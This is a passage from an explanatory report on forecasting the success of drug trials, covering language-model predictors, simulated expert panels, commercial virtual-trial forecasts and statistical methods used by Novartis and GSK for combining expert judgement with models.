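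When the researchers trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in ranking. They suspect that calibration carried over because half the hypotheses were true in every area. Drug trials don't have that base rate, so a model trained on laboratory results might be neither better calibrated on trials nor better at ranking them. Training on trials directly would be hard, because no company has tens of thousands of past dossiers. Recalibrating an existing model takes far fewer cases but doesn't change its ranking.

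Every model also overreacted to individual results. If a result justifies raising a forecast from 50% to 60%, the odds should move from 1:1 to 1.5:1. A model that reacts twice as strongly as it should moves them to 2.25:1, or 69%. Qwen3 without training or time to reason reacted about eight times too strongly, though some of this is random variation between its answers, which the measure can't separate from real overreaction. The version trained to state probabilities came closest to reacting by the right amount. The classifier had the best Brier score but still reacted more than twice as strongly as it should, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee that a model weighs each document well.

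### One model playing a panel

Another approach simulates an expert panel. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts answered in Delphi rounds, and the model also wrote the anonymous summaries between rounds.

The first tests used three cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure how often AI agents complete hacking tasks. The panel estimated one agent's success rate after seeing the other agents' rates. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while averaging the other agents' rates was off by 12 to 20. Most of the skill came from the agents' names, and the estimates were close to useless when the agents and benchmarks were disguised. Using names to judge which agents are stronger is legitimate, but a drug's name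 could equally let a model recall the trial result.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. In the first cybersecurity study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed with help from AI systems of varying ability.

| Comparison | Average difference (percentage points) |
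|---|---|
| Two human panels | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.1 panel and the first human panel | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel and the first human panel | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.1 with specialist personas and with five identical "superforecasters" | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, same change of personas | 1.9 |

The choice of personas had little effect on the results, although the choice of human experts had a large one. This makes the model's answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Five personas on one model share its knowledge and its mistakes, so averaging their forecasts improves accuracy very little. In the second cybersecurity study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before they saw one another's answers. If five forecasts scatter by that much around their average, averaging improves the Brier score by only 0.024², or about 0.0006. The same persona on different models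 differed by 4.8 points, so a company that wants a second opinion should ask another model rather than add another persona.

The main advantage is that an analyst can rerun the panel. In the second cybersecurity study, the model's estimates of ransom payments were far too low. Its written reasoning showed that most personas had multiplied the average ransom by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question asked only about victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. They also added recent observations to the sea-level briefing, which lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by 11% to 28%. A drug company could update its briefing in the same way after a rival's trial reports, or remove one document at a time to see which ones affect the forecast most. It could also run hundreds of past programs through the panel without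 using thousands of hours of experts' time.

Neither study shows that a model can forecast a drug trial from a dossier. Igoe and colleagues used short summaries in a standard format, chosen by researchers with no stake in the answer, whereas the evidence on a drug program mixes different doses, patients and endpoints, and the sponsor writes much of it. Lorenz and Fritz could check accuracy only on the benchmarks, where the missing number usually lay among known ones. Their other comparisons measure agreement with human experts, which would be weak evidence of accuracy on trials because independent oncologists and neurologists have often forecast trials badly.

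### Simulated trials for sale

Some companies sell forecasts from simulated trials, in which virtual patients take a model of the drug. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026, Reuters) describes two of them. QuantHealth in Tel Aviv uses real patients' records to simulate how individual patients would respond. BioinvestGPT in Copenhagen uses DNA sequencing data to simulate a body that fits the trial's eligibility criteria.

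In July 2026 BioinvestGPT forecast that del-desiran, Novartis's drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would show no significant benefit, although Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year. The phase 3 trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis shares fell 11%. BioinvestGPT had given Reuters its analyses of several prominent trials before the results were known, and five of the first six forecasts were correct.

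| Drug | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (muscular dystrophy) | no significant benefit | as forecast |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | success | as forecast |
| Wainua (heart disease) | weak benefit | as forecast |
| Ziltivekimab (heart disease) | failure | as forecast |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | success | as forecast |
| Pelacarsen (heart disease) | success | failure |

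Because the company gave its forecasts to a journalist in advance, it could not change them or hide the miss. But six trials is a small sample. Someone tossing a coin for each trial would get at least five right 11% of the time (7 in 64). If ten companies did this, there is a 69% chance that at least one would get five or more right, and that company would be the most likely to get press coverage.

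A coin flip may also be too weak a baseline. It is fair for typical phase 3 trials, since about 55% of programs across the industry get through phase 3. (Beasley's figure of about 12% is the share of all drug candidates that win approval, which is the wrong base rate for late trials.) But well-known drugs have a lot of public evidence. An informed reader with a 70% chance of forecasting each of these trials correctly would have a 42% chance of getting at least five of six right. Forecasting failure for every trial would have been right four times out of six, counting Wainua's weak benefit as a failure.

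It is also unclear who chose the trials. BioinvestGPT has made forecasts for many trials, and if it chose the ones it was most confident about, its record on the rest could be worse. The published forecasts predict outcomes without giving probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score or compare them with a base rate. "Weak benefit" is vague enough to fit several results.

Another BioinvestGPT forecast came true on 3 December. It had predicted that Biogen's litifilimab would fail in two phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, the most common type of lupus, and *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE* (Campbell, 2026) reported that both missed their primary endpoint. Counting the trials separately brings the record to seven out of eight, which coin tosses would match or beat 3.5% of the time. But both trials tested the same drug in the same disease, so they are closer to one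 success than two. Counting them as one gives six out of seven, which coin tosses would match or beat 6% of the time.

Before the result, Biogen's Diana Gallagher objected that only two biologic drugs had won approval for lupus, so algorithms that rely on past data would be prone to predict failure. That tendency could explain a correct forecast as well as an incorrect one. The drug succeeded in a third trial, in lupus of the skin, for which Beasley reports no forecast. Predicting that success as well as the failure would have been a much better test than predicting failure alone in a disease where most drugs fail. The skin result also matters commercially, because analysts still see a sizeable market for that form (Bell, 2026, *Biogen's closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials*).

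After BioinvestGPT's pelacarsen forecast proved wrong, its co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the simulation had ignored inherited differences in the size of the particle that the drug targets. This may be true, but the makers of a detailed simulation can always find something to adjust after a failure. Only forecasts of new trials can show whether the adjustment helped.

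### What people still have to supply

A language model can't use facts that nobody has written down, such as a site visitor's doubts about the raters. Rare events are less of a problem for it than for a predictor trained on registry entries. Once someone adds to the dossier that the first two bapineuzumab trials failed, the model doesn't need earlier examples to infer what this means for the other two.

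People also choose which documents the model reads. Suppose a company has run four small studies, and a favourable result is twice as likely if the drug works, while an unfavourable one is twice as likely if it doesn't. Two favourable and two unfavourable results cancel out, so a forecast that starts at 50% should stay there. If the company includes only the two favourable studies, the odds become 4:1 and the forecast rises to 80%. Even a model that reasoned perfectly could allow for the missing studies only if it knew how many the company had run.

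When a model is tested on a past program, a dossier assembled today from old documents can be biased by hindsight. An employee who knows that the drug damaged patients' livers will probably include the liver data, which might have gone unnoticed among hundreds of other tables at the time. A fair test needs the dossier as it stood before the trial.

The sponsor also influences the wording. "Spin" is reporting that makes results look better than they are, for example by dropping a failed primary endpoint and highlighting a secondary one that succeeded. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Those audits covered published papers, and a company's internal documents may be franker or more promotional.

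Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, measured how much spin sways language models. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had missed their primary endpoints, along with versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin, and asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Human experts had rated the benefit 0.71 points higher after reading the version with spin, and every model's rating rose by more than that. Even models that were good at detecting spin when asked about it gave inflated ratings. These models are now old, and warning them about the spin reduced its effect. But forecasting a drug's chances depends on this kind of judgement.

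Newer models showed a similar weakness with numbers. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models four conflicting estimates of quantities such as customer retention. One estimate sometimes came with impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval only 0.06 points wide from a sample of 2,400. Impossible statistics increased an estimate's influence about 74% as much as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time when it was shown the retention claim by itself. Giving it a checklist of the exact errors to look for reduced its reliance on the impossible statistics, but also reduced its reliance on valid ones by about half as much.

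These results suggest having the model check each document separately before combining them into a forecast, although Pradhan and Goley did not test this. A program can also compare the endpoints in the sponsor's reports with those in the registry. Ajdovec and colleagues got 90% accuracy on a version of this task by combining three small language models, but always answering "different" would have been 79% accurate.

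The more basic safeguard is to stop the project team from assembling the dossier alone. An independent panel could list the studies and data it expects before it sees what the team provides, then ask about whatever is missing. The experts who know the program best could add unrecorded facts and correct errors under their own names. Their hopes could still affect what they add, but a written claim about a trial site is easier to check than a 60% probability estimate.

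## Combining expert judgement with a statistical model

A company that has both a model's forecast and its own team's estimate for a trial needs a single number for the budget. Suppose a text-based predictor gives a drug a 40% chance of success in phase 3, and the project team, which has seen unpublished phase 2 data, says 75%. The company's records show that its teams' past estimates were 16 points too high on average, the same gap as in the survey of investigators. If the trial costs $200 million and a successful drug is worth $500 million, as before, the company breaks even at a 40% chance of success, the same as the model's forecast.

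The usual ways of combining the two numbers give very different answers, because each makes a different assumption about what the 75% contains.

| Method | Forecast | Expected gain from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | $0 |
| Subtract 16 points from the team, then average | 49.5% | $47.5 million |
| Plain average | 57.5% | $87.5 million |
| Average of the log-odds | 58.6% | $93 million |
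| Update the model's odds on the phase 2 result | 62.5% | $112.5 million |
| Team alone | 75% | $175 million |

### Averages and weights

As with any panel, the plain average of the model's and the team's forecasts can't score worse than the mean of their two scores, but it can score worse than the better of the two. It also keeps half of the team's overestimate, so if the model is right on average and the team is 16 points too high, the combined forecast is 8 points too high.

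Some forecasters average the log-odds instead. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 40% is odds of 0.67 and 75% is odds of 3. The rule is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{m}{1-m} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $m$ is the model's forecast, $t$ is the team's and $p$ is the combination. Here the two logarithms are −0.41 and 1.10, and their average of 0.35 corresponds to 58.6%. This is almost the same as the plain average because neither forecast is extreme. If the model said 2% and the team 50%, the plain average would be 26% and the log-odds average 12.5%.

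Averaging log-odds gives more influence to whichever forecaster is closer to 0% or 100%. That helps if the extreme forecasts are well founded. It would be risky with Doane's neuroscience model, which seems to be wrong too often when it is nearly certain. A forecast of exactly 0% would also force the combined forecast to 0%, whatever the team's forecast was. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that researchers who pool language models' forecasts also use the median and the geometric mean. The median of two forecasts is the same as their plain average.

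Equal weights are a convenient default. The best weights depend on how large each forecaster's errors are and on whether they make the same errors. Let $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_t$ be the typical sizes of the model's and the team's errors, after removing any general inflation, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The team's forecast should get the weight

$$w = \frac{\sigma_m^2 - \rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_t}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_t^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_t}$$

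Suppose the model is typically off by 15 points from the true chance and the team, after correction to 59%, by 20 points.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the team | Combined forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 46.8% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 23% | 44.4% | 14.4 points |
| 0.75 | 0% | 40% | 15 points |

The team is less accurate than the model in all three rows. Including its judgement still improves the forecast when its errors are uncorrelated with the model's, but not when the correlation is 0.75.

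Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found the same pattern among language models answering yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Many leading models made highly correlated forecasts, so adding more of them helped little. Grok 4 improved the combined forecasts more than its accuracy alone would suggest, because its forecasts were less like the others'. A project team's errors probably differ a good deal from those of a model that reads only the registry, but would differ less from those of a model that reads the team's dossier. The team should therefore get less weight once the company has given the model its data.

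### Correcting the team's forecast

The simplest recalibration, subtracting 16 points, turns 75% into 59%. But it breaks down near the ends of the scale, where it would turn 10% into −6%. Analysts usually fit a line to the log-odds instead:

$$\ln\frac{t^*}{1-t^*} = a + b\,\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $t^*$ is the corrected forecast, $a$ removes general inflation, and a value of $b$ below 1 pulls extreme forecasts towards 50%. With $b = 1$ and $a = -0.73$, a forecast of 75% becomes 59%, as before, while 95% becomes 90% and 10% becomes 5%.

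The correction is uncertain. If it is estimated from about 40 past results, the real inflation could plausibly be between 0 and 32 points, and the corrected average for the example program would lie between 41.5% and 57.5%. An average of 41.5% would barely justify the trial. The model's 40% needs to be corrected against past results too, because text-based predictors can also be badly calibrated.

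Analysts can also correct an expert's whole distribution for a quantity such as a drug's effect. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, did this with forecasts of how many radar-tracked objects would go into orbit each year. One expert had given 90% ranges for 26 years. The true value fell outside 18 of them, while a well-calibrated expert would be expected to miss two or three. Clemen and Lichtendahl used this record to estimate how far to shift the expert's central guess and how much to stretch the range on each side. The correction changed a new forecast of 712 (range 572 to 865) to 335 (range 2 to 1,490).

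Clemen and Lichtendahl also fitted a version that learned from all seven experts in the study at once, which let them correct the forecasts of a new expert with no record. A drug company could do the same for a new project leader who has no past forecasts. Widening the experts' distributions usually lowers a PoS that is above 50%. Clemen and Lichtendahl did not check whether their corrected ranges contained the true value more often on new questions.

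Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who warned in 1971 that if experts suspect someone is adjusting their judgements, both sides may end up on "the escalator to perdition". A team that knows about the 16-point deduction can say 91% to end up with 75%. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong reply, but think most experts would like to be well calibrated. That may be true of engineers counting space debris, but it is less likely to be true of a team whose budget depends on the answer. A company can limit the problem by refitting the correction regularly, though the correction will always lag behind a team that changes its behaviour.

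### Updating on the evidence behind the estimate

Another method ignores the team's number and uses the evidence behind it. Suppose the unpublished phase 2 data show that higher doses worked better. Suppose also that half of the drugs that go on to succeed in phase 3 show this pattern in phase 2, compared with a fifth of those that fail. The result is then 2.5 times likelier if the drug is going to succeed. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's odds by this figure, the likelihood ratio:

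$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 2.5 = 1.67, \qquad \frac{1.67}{1 + 1.67} = 62.5\%$$

This is higher than both the model's 40% and the team's corrected 59%. An average always lies between the forecasts it combines, but an update can fall outside that range because it adds evidence that one forecaster lacked. The team's corrected figure may be lower because the team also knows less favourable facts, or because this particular team inflated its estimate by less than 16 points.

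The team's 75% is its conclusion from all its evidence, so it already includes the base rate, as does the model's 40%. Treating the 75% as new evidence and multiplying the model's odds by the team's odds of 3, which gives 67%, therefore counts the base rate twice.

The error is easiest to see when nobody knows anything. Suppose the base rate is 30% and both the model and the team, having no other information, say 30%. Multiplying their odds gives 0.43 × 0.43, or 0.18, which is a forecast of 16%. The forecast has nearly halved without any evidence against the drug. Dividing once by the odds of the base rate fixes this:

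$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{model's odds} \times \text{team's odds}}{\text{odds of the base rate}}$$

The formula now returns 30%, as it should. But it still counts any other shared evidence twice. Suppose the registry entry shows that regulators have already approved the drug for another disease, and this fact alone justifies raising the forecast from 30% to 45%. The model and the team both forecast 45%, but the formula returns 61% instead of 45%. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know which facts changed the team's forecast and by how much, and teams rarely record that.

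The phase 2 result is mostly new information because it was not in the model's input. However, the model may already have raised its forecast because a large planned enrolment is a sign of good results. The likelihood ratio therefore has to come from comparing programs with similar text. If, among drugs with equally large planned trials, 75% of those that succeed and 50% of those that fail show the dose pattern, the ratio is 1.5 and a 40% forecast rises only to 50%.

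A company seldom has enough past programs to measure such ratios, so experts may have to estimate them, and these estimates can also be too optimistic. But an estimate that a particular result is 2.5 times as likely for drugs that succeed as for drugs that fail is narrower than an estimate that the drug has a 75% chance of success. Colleagues can check the ratio against the phase 2 results of similar drugs.

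### Adjustments and ratings

In many companies, experts adjust a base rate or a model's forecast. *A New Comprehensive Approach to Assess the Probability of Success* (2022), by statisticians at Novartis, criticises companies that let experts adjust industry rates using undocumented criteria. The rates also often use a looser definition of success than the sales forecasts do. A company that multiplies the chance of approval by the sales forecast for a drug that meets all its targets will overvalue the drug, even if both numbers are right.

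Experts who adjust a model's forecast also see too many exceptions, a problem Grove and Meehl described. A company could cap changes at 10 percentage points, which would let the team raise the example program's forecast from 40% to at most 50%. The cap would limit the damage from optimism, but it would also block the most important adjustments. If two identical trials of the drug have just failed, the forecast should fall from 40% to almost zero. A sensible rule would allow large changes only for a short list of decisive facts that the company agrees on beforehand.

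The alternative is to ask experts for facts or ratings and let a model weigh them. For example, the company might ask whether higher doses worked better in phase 2. With the rates above, a yes raises the example program's forecast from 40% to 62.5%, and a no lowers it to 29%. The company must ask the same question about every program, because a team that chose which facts to mention could push the forecast up, just as it could by choosing which documents a language model reads.

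### Novartis's method

*Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes a Novartis method that combines most of these ideas for programs at the end of phase 2. Success means that the drug achieves significant results on its main endpoints in every phase 3 trial, has no safety problem serious enough to end development, wins approval, and meets the company's targets on all the endpoints it needs for doctors and insurers to adopt it.

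The calculation starts with benchmark success rates. Hampson and colleagues fitted simple models to a commercial database of 7,956 programs with results between 2007 and 2018. The models adjust the rates for features such as the disease area, the type of molecule and whether regulators had already approved the drug for another use. The approval model has just two features because only 164 of 1,308 applications had failed.

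They then turn the benchmark into a prior distribution for the drug's effect, a mixture of two bell curves. One is centred on no effect and the other on the company's target. They choose the weights so that a standard series of trials, run on drugs with effects drawn from this mixture, would succeed at the benchmark rate. The benchmark enters the calculation once, before any data on the drug.

The benchmark has to include the phase that the data come from. Drugs that reach phase 3 succeed more often than drugs that enter phase 2, partly because they were selected for good phase 2 results. If the analysts based the prior on the phase 3 success rate alone and then added the phase 2 results, they would count those results twice.

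Hampson and colleagues illustrate this with an unnamed heart and metabolic drug that Novartis had already begun testing in phase 3. The drug had completed an early phase 2 trial. The benchmark chances of showing efficacy in early phase 2, late phase 2 and phase 3 were 72%, 72% and 76%, which multiply to 39%. To match this figure, the team put 23% of the prior's weight on the no-effect curve and 77% on the target curve.

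The next step adds the phase 2 data. The drug had lowered a biomarker by an estimated 23% relative to control, close to the target of 25%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 36%. Ignoring differences between trials, this estimate is about four times as likely under the target curve as under the no-effect curve, so the weight on no effect falls from 23% to about 7%. The update works as in the dose example, except that the statisticians calculate the ratio from the trial data instead of the team supplying it.

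The prior also guards against a version of the optimizer's curse. A company tends to start phase 3 after a favourable phase 2 result, so the estimated effect is on average too large, especially after a small trial. The no-effect curve pulls weak estimates down, and its influence shrinks as the phase 2 trial gets larger or its result gets stronger. Earlier work at Pfizer had suggested cutting every phase 2 estimate by 10%, regardless of the trial's size.

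Phase 2 and phase 3 trials often differ in their endpoints, patients or control treatments. If enough past trials measured both endpoints, statisticians can use them to estimate the relationship between the two. If not, Novartis asks experts to judge the relationship, using the SHELF extension method from the asthma workshop. The biomarker trial needed expert judgement because phase 3 would count repeated clinical events and deaths instead.

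Four Novartis experts took part, three of them from the program's team. Each received 25 chips, each representing a 4% probability, and spread them over possible effects on clinical events, assuming first that the drug lowered the biomarker by 28%, then by 24%, then by 19%. They did the same for deaths. The meeting ran short of time, so the statisticians averaged the four distributions instead of asking for a consensus. The combined median was a reduction of about 21% in the event rate. Simulated phase 3 trials then gave the following results.

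| The program achieves | Probability |
|---|---|
| A significant reduction in events | 57% |
| Also the 15% target for events and a favourable trend in deaths | 50% |
| Also no safety problem that ends development | 48% |
| Also approval and all other targets | 38% |

Given the phase 2 data, the drug was 99.8% likely to affect the biomarker in phase 3, but only 57% likely to produce a significant reduction in events. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from random variation in the phase 3 trial and from the experts' beliefs about the link between the biomarker and patients' health. The project team had three of the four votes on that link. If its members were too optimistic, the careful treatment of the benchmarks and the phase 2 data would not have corrected the error.

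The final step, from 48% to 38%, uses the team's ratings of its program as low, medium or high risk on five matters that the trials may not reveal, such as whether regulators agree with the trial design and whether there are manufacturing problems. To estimate the chance of failure for a given set of ratings, Hampson and colleagues sent questionnaires to 46 senior colleagues, asking how many of 100 hypothetical programs with those ratings would fail to win approval and market access after a successful phase 3. They received 30 usable replies.

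The questionnaire gave these colleagues a historical success rate of about 90% for applications. Their answers therefore already reflected that base rate, so the statisticians divided out its odds before applying the answers to the drug's own benchmark of 88%. The team had rated one risk as medium and the rest as low, which lowered the estimate from 88% to 80%. This division avoids counting the base rate twice, and it works here because everyone knew which base rate the experts had started from.

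Hampson and colleagues do not test the method's accuracy. They worked through this one program retrospectively, before its phase 3 results were out, and do not report how it ended. They say their experience piloting the method leads them to believe it produces more accurate estimates. The other published pilot provides only one result, the failure of an asthma drug. A company would need many finished programs to know whether the method improves the Brier score. Even if it doesn't, the method is useful because it makes the sources of an estimate easier to inspect.

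Combining expert judgement with a statistical model has since become routine. In a talk, Novartis (2025) called the practice well established and described its approach as modelling where there are data and asking experts to fill the gaps. In one example, a planned trial included children, but earlier trials had enrolled only adults. Patients who dropped out would count as treatment failures, and the trial's power ranged from 68% to 90% depending on the dropout rates and the drug's effect. Statisticians used past trials to model the drug's effect and the dropout rates, and asked experts only about dropout among children.

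Some drugs skip phase 2. Novartis' *Duke Industry Statistical Symposium 2026* (2026), a talk about such programs, describes the benchmark prior as a principled fallback for them. The forecast then contains little about the drug beyond its category and trial design, so experts with private laboratory data might have more to add than usual. Neither talk compares past forecasts with results.

### GSK and AstraZeneca

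GSK relies more on its experts. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes more than 30 SHELF sessions that the company ran in 2015 and 2016. The statisticians used the resulting distributions in assurance calculations. *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework* adds that GSK breaks the overall assurance into a series of conditional probabilities, which shows how much risk each planned trial would remove.

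GSK also uses industry success rates differently from Novartis. Its facilitators show them to the experts as background, and an expert who thinks a drug will do better than average has to explain why. This may restrain optimism, but nobody can tell afterwards how much weight each expert gave the base rate. The resulting PoS already reflects the base rate, so a company that multiplied a model's odds by it would count the base rate twice.

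GSK had both a model's forecast and an expert forecast for one program, a combination of two rhinitis treatments that had done well in a phase 2 trial exposing patients to controlled amounts of allergen. Phase 3 would test it in everyday conditions. The model, fitted to similar drugs that had been through both kinds of trial, gave a PoS of about 80%, while the consensus of six experts was about 55%. The experts ruled out very large effects, which the model allowed for. They also ruled out the combination working worse than one of its ingredients alone.

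GSK used the experts' forecast of 55%, not the model's 80%, and ran its two phase 3 trials one after the other to limit the possible loss. The experts had seen the same data as the model, and the average of the two forecasts would have been 67.5%. Dallow and colleagues call the model's figure over-optimistic, but they don't report the phase 3 results, so there is no way to tell which forecast was better. The case does show that experts in a structured session can be more cautious than a model.

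Another session raised a concern that no trial record would contain. The planned trial, in a rare disease, required patients to have had at least two flare-ups in the past year. A doctor on the panel warned that investigators eager to enrol people might temporarily cut patients' usual medication to provoke flare-ups, then restore it. The trial would then enrol many stable patients who were unlikely to have flare-ups on placebo, leaving the drug little to prevent. Another doctor disagreed, so the facilitators gave the decision-makers a separate PoS for each view. The team also tightened the entry rules. Averaging the two doctors' forecasts with a model's would have hidden the enrolment problem.

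Dallow and colleagues recognise that the real test is to compare many elicited distributions with final results, and leave it for the future.

*Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues, 2022), written partly by AstraZeneca and GSK staff, covers rules for acting on a trial's result. It doesn't combine a team's forecast with a model's. In an Alzheimer's example, a company decides before phase 2 starts that it will continue if there is more than a 70% probability that the drug improves a memory and thinking score by at least 2 points, and stop if there is more than a 90% probability that the improvement is below 3 points. Project teams should use their judgement to set such rules, in the paper's view, and the company can then apply them automatically. A team that sets the rule before seeing the data has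 less opportunity to explain away a bad result. Abellan and colleagues report the rule's error rates under assumed drug effects, but not how real decisions turned out.

### Testing whether experts add anything

An expert who is less accurate than a model can still improve its forecasts, so comparing their accuracy doesn't settle whether to use the expert. The relevant test is whether a weighted combination of the two forecasts is more accurate than the model's forecast alone, on trials not used to set the weights.

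An analyst can run it by fitting this formula to a company's older trials:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{m}{1-m} + c\,\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The analyst refits the formula that combines the two forecasts without the team's forecast $t$, leaving only the model's forecast $m$. The analyst then compares the Brier scores of the two versions on later trials. If the version with $t$ has the lower score, the team's forecast has added predictive information to the model's.

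Comparing the combination with the raw model would be misleading. Suppose the model forecasts a 40% chance of success for each trial in a group, and 55% of them succeed. Averaging its forecasts with a constant 75% from someone who knows nothing about the trials would improve the Brier score from 0.270 to 0.248, because the 75% happens to offset the model's underestimate. The constants $a$ and $b$ correct the model's calibration first, so the expert gets no credit for that correction.

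Another version of the test, from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), pairs cases that the model can't distinguish and randomly swaps the expert's forecasts within each pair. The swaps make no difference on average if the expert knows nothing beyond the model's inputs, so a drop in accuracy is evidence that the expert had extra information. The test showed that emergency doctors treating patients with bleeding in the gut used valuable information that a standard risk score lacked. The same could be true of drug developers even if a model beats them overall.

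Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use the same idea to decide when to consult the expert. They found that algorithms often did better than people on average, but that human judgement improved the predictions for particular groups of cases that could be identified in advance. A drug company might find that its experts improve predictions for drugs with a new mechanism but not for drugs of a familiar type, and it would then save their time for the new mechanisms.

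The main difficulty is the number of trials. Suppose the model gives every trial in a group a 40% probability, and the team can separate the better half from the worse half.

| What the team knows | True gain in Brier score | Trials needed for a gain of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Half the trials have a 60% chance, half 20% | 0.040 | about 80 |
| Half have a 50% chance, half 30% | 0.010 | about 370 |

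With 40 trials, the standard error of the gain in the second row is 0.015, which is larger than the gain. A team with this knowledge would appear to make the forecasts worse in about a quarter of such tests. A team that assigned 50% and 30% at random would appear to improve them about as often.

The paired test does no better. Forty trials make 20 pairs, and only about ten of these will contain one success and one failure. If the team has real skill and gives the success the higher forecast in 65% of such pairs, it still has only a 9% chance of being right in at least nine of the ten, which is the minimum for a statistically significant result. An 80% chance of detecting this skill would take about 280 trials.

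These figures assume the analyst already knows the weights. If 20 of the 40 trials are used to fit $a$, $b$ and $c$, they will contain about eight successes, and the fitted weights could be far from the best ones. A fixed 50:50 average may well predict new trials better. The record is also missing the programs the company dropped.

### Evidence from other kinds of forecast

Other fields have enough outcomes for such comparisons, and the results are mixed. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch studied five business forecasting problems, such as predicting catalogue sales of fashion items and how many customers would redeem coupons. A combination of model and manager always beat either alone. On data held back from the fitting, it explained an average of 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. They recommended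 weighting the model and the manager equally.

Blattberg and Hoch provide the most favourable evidence for combining expert and model forecasts. Drug companies resemble the firms they studied in one important way, because managers in both may know things that the database leaves out. But a manager who forecasts clothing sales makes many forecasts a year and learns each result within a season, while a drug project leader may wait years to learn the outcome of one trial and has much more to lose if the forecast is low.

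In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations worked best on tasks where people were already better than the AI. When the AI was better, people tended to make its answers worse.

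In most of these experiments a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, as a team does when it adjusts a model's forecast. The results apply less to averages with fixed weights, because nobody can then overrule the model when it is right. Still, a team with strong private data could well be better than a model that reads only the registry, and combining the two would then be promising.

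Studies of language models have produced conflicting results. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and 20 language models forecast how new ventures would do before anyone knew the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better alone than its combination with the best human expert and better than every larger group, including one that pooled all the people and models. But the researchers could identify the best model only afterwards. A company choosing in advance might pick the wrong one, and averaging forecasts protects against that.

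Medical diagnosis gave the opposite result. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, and adding one AI model to a group of doctors noticeably improved its diagnoses, because people and models made different mistakes. Both worked from the written cases, so experts may be able to improve a forecast even without private information. It is less clear that their mistakes about drug trials would be different in a useful way, since independent oncologists and neurologists have sometimes forecast trials badly.

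The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which help from an AI model made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the model to be overconfident. But a company that already has a model needs to know whether adding human judgement would make the model's forecasts more accurate, which this result doesn't show.

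None of the drug-trial studies cited here tests combined expert and model forecasts against trial results. Hampson and colleagues and Dallow and colleagues build forecasts from both data and judgement, but do not score them against results. The studies of oncologists, trial investigators and text-based predictors did not combine expert and model forecasts. Someone may have run such a test inside a company or published one elsewhere.

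A company with a long record, such as Eli Lilly, could fairly easily test whether the panel's forecasts improve the formula's predictions. Once the company had run a model on its past programs, an analyst could fit the formula with and without the panel's forecasts on the older programs in each phase, then score both versions on the newer ones.
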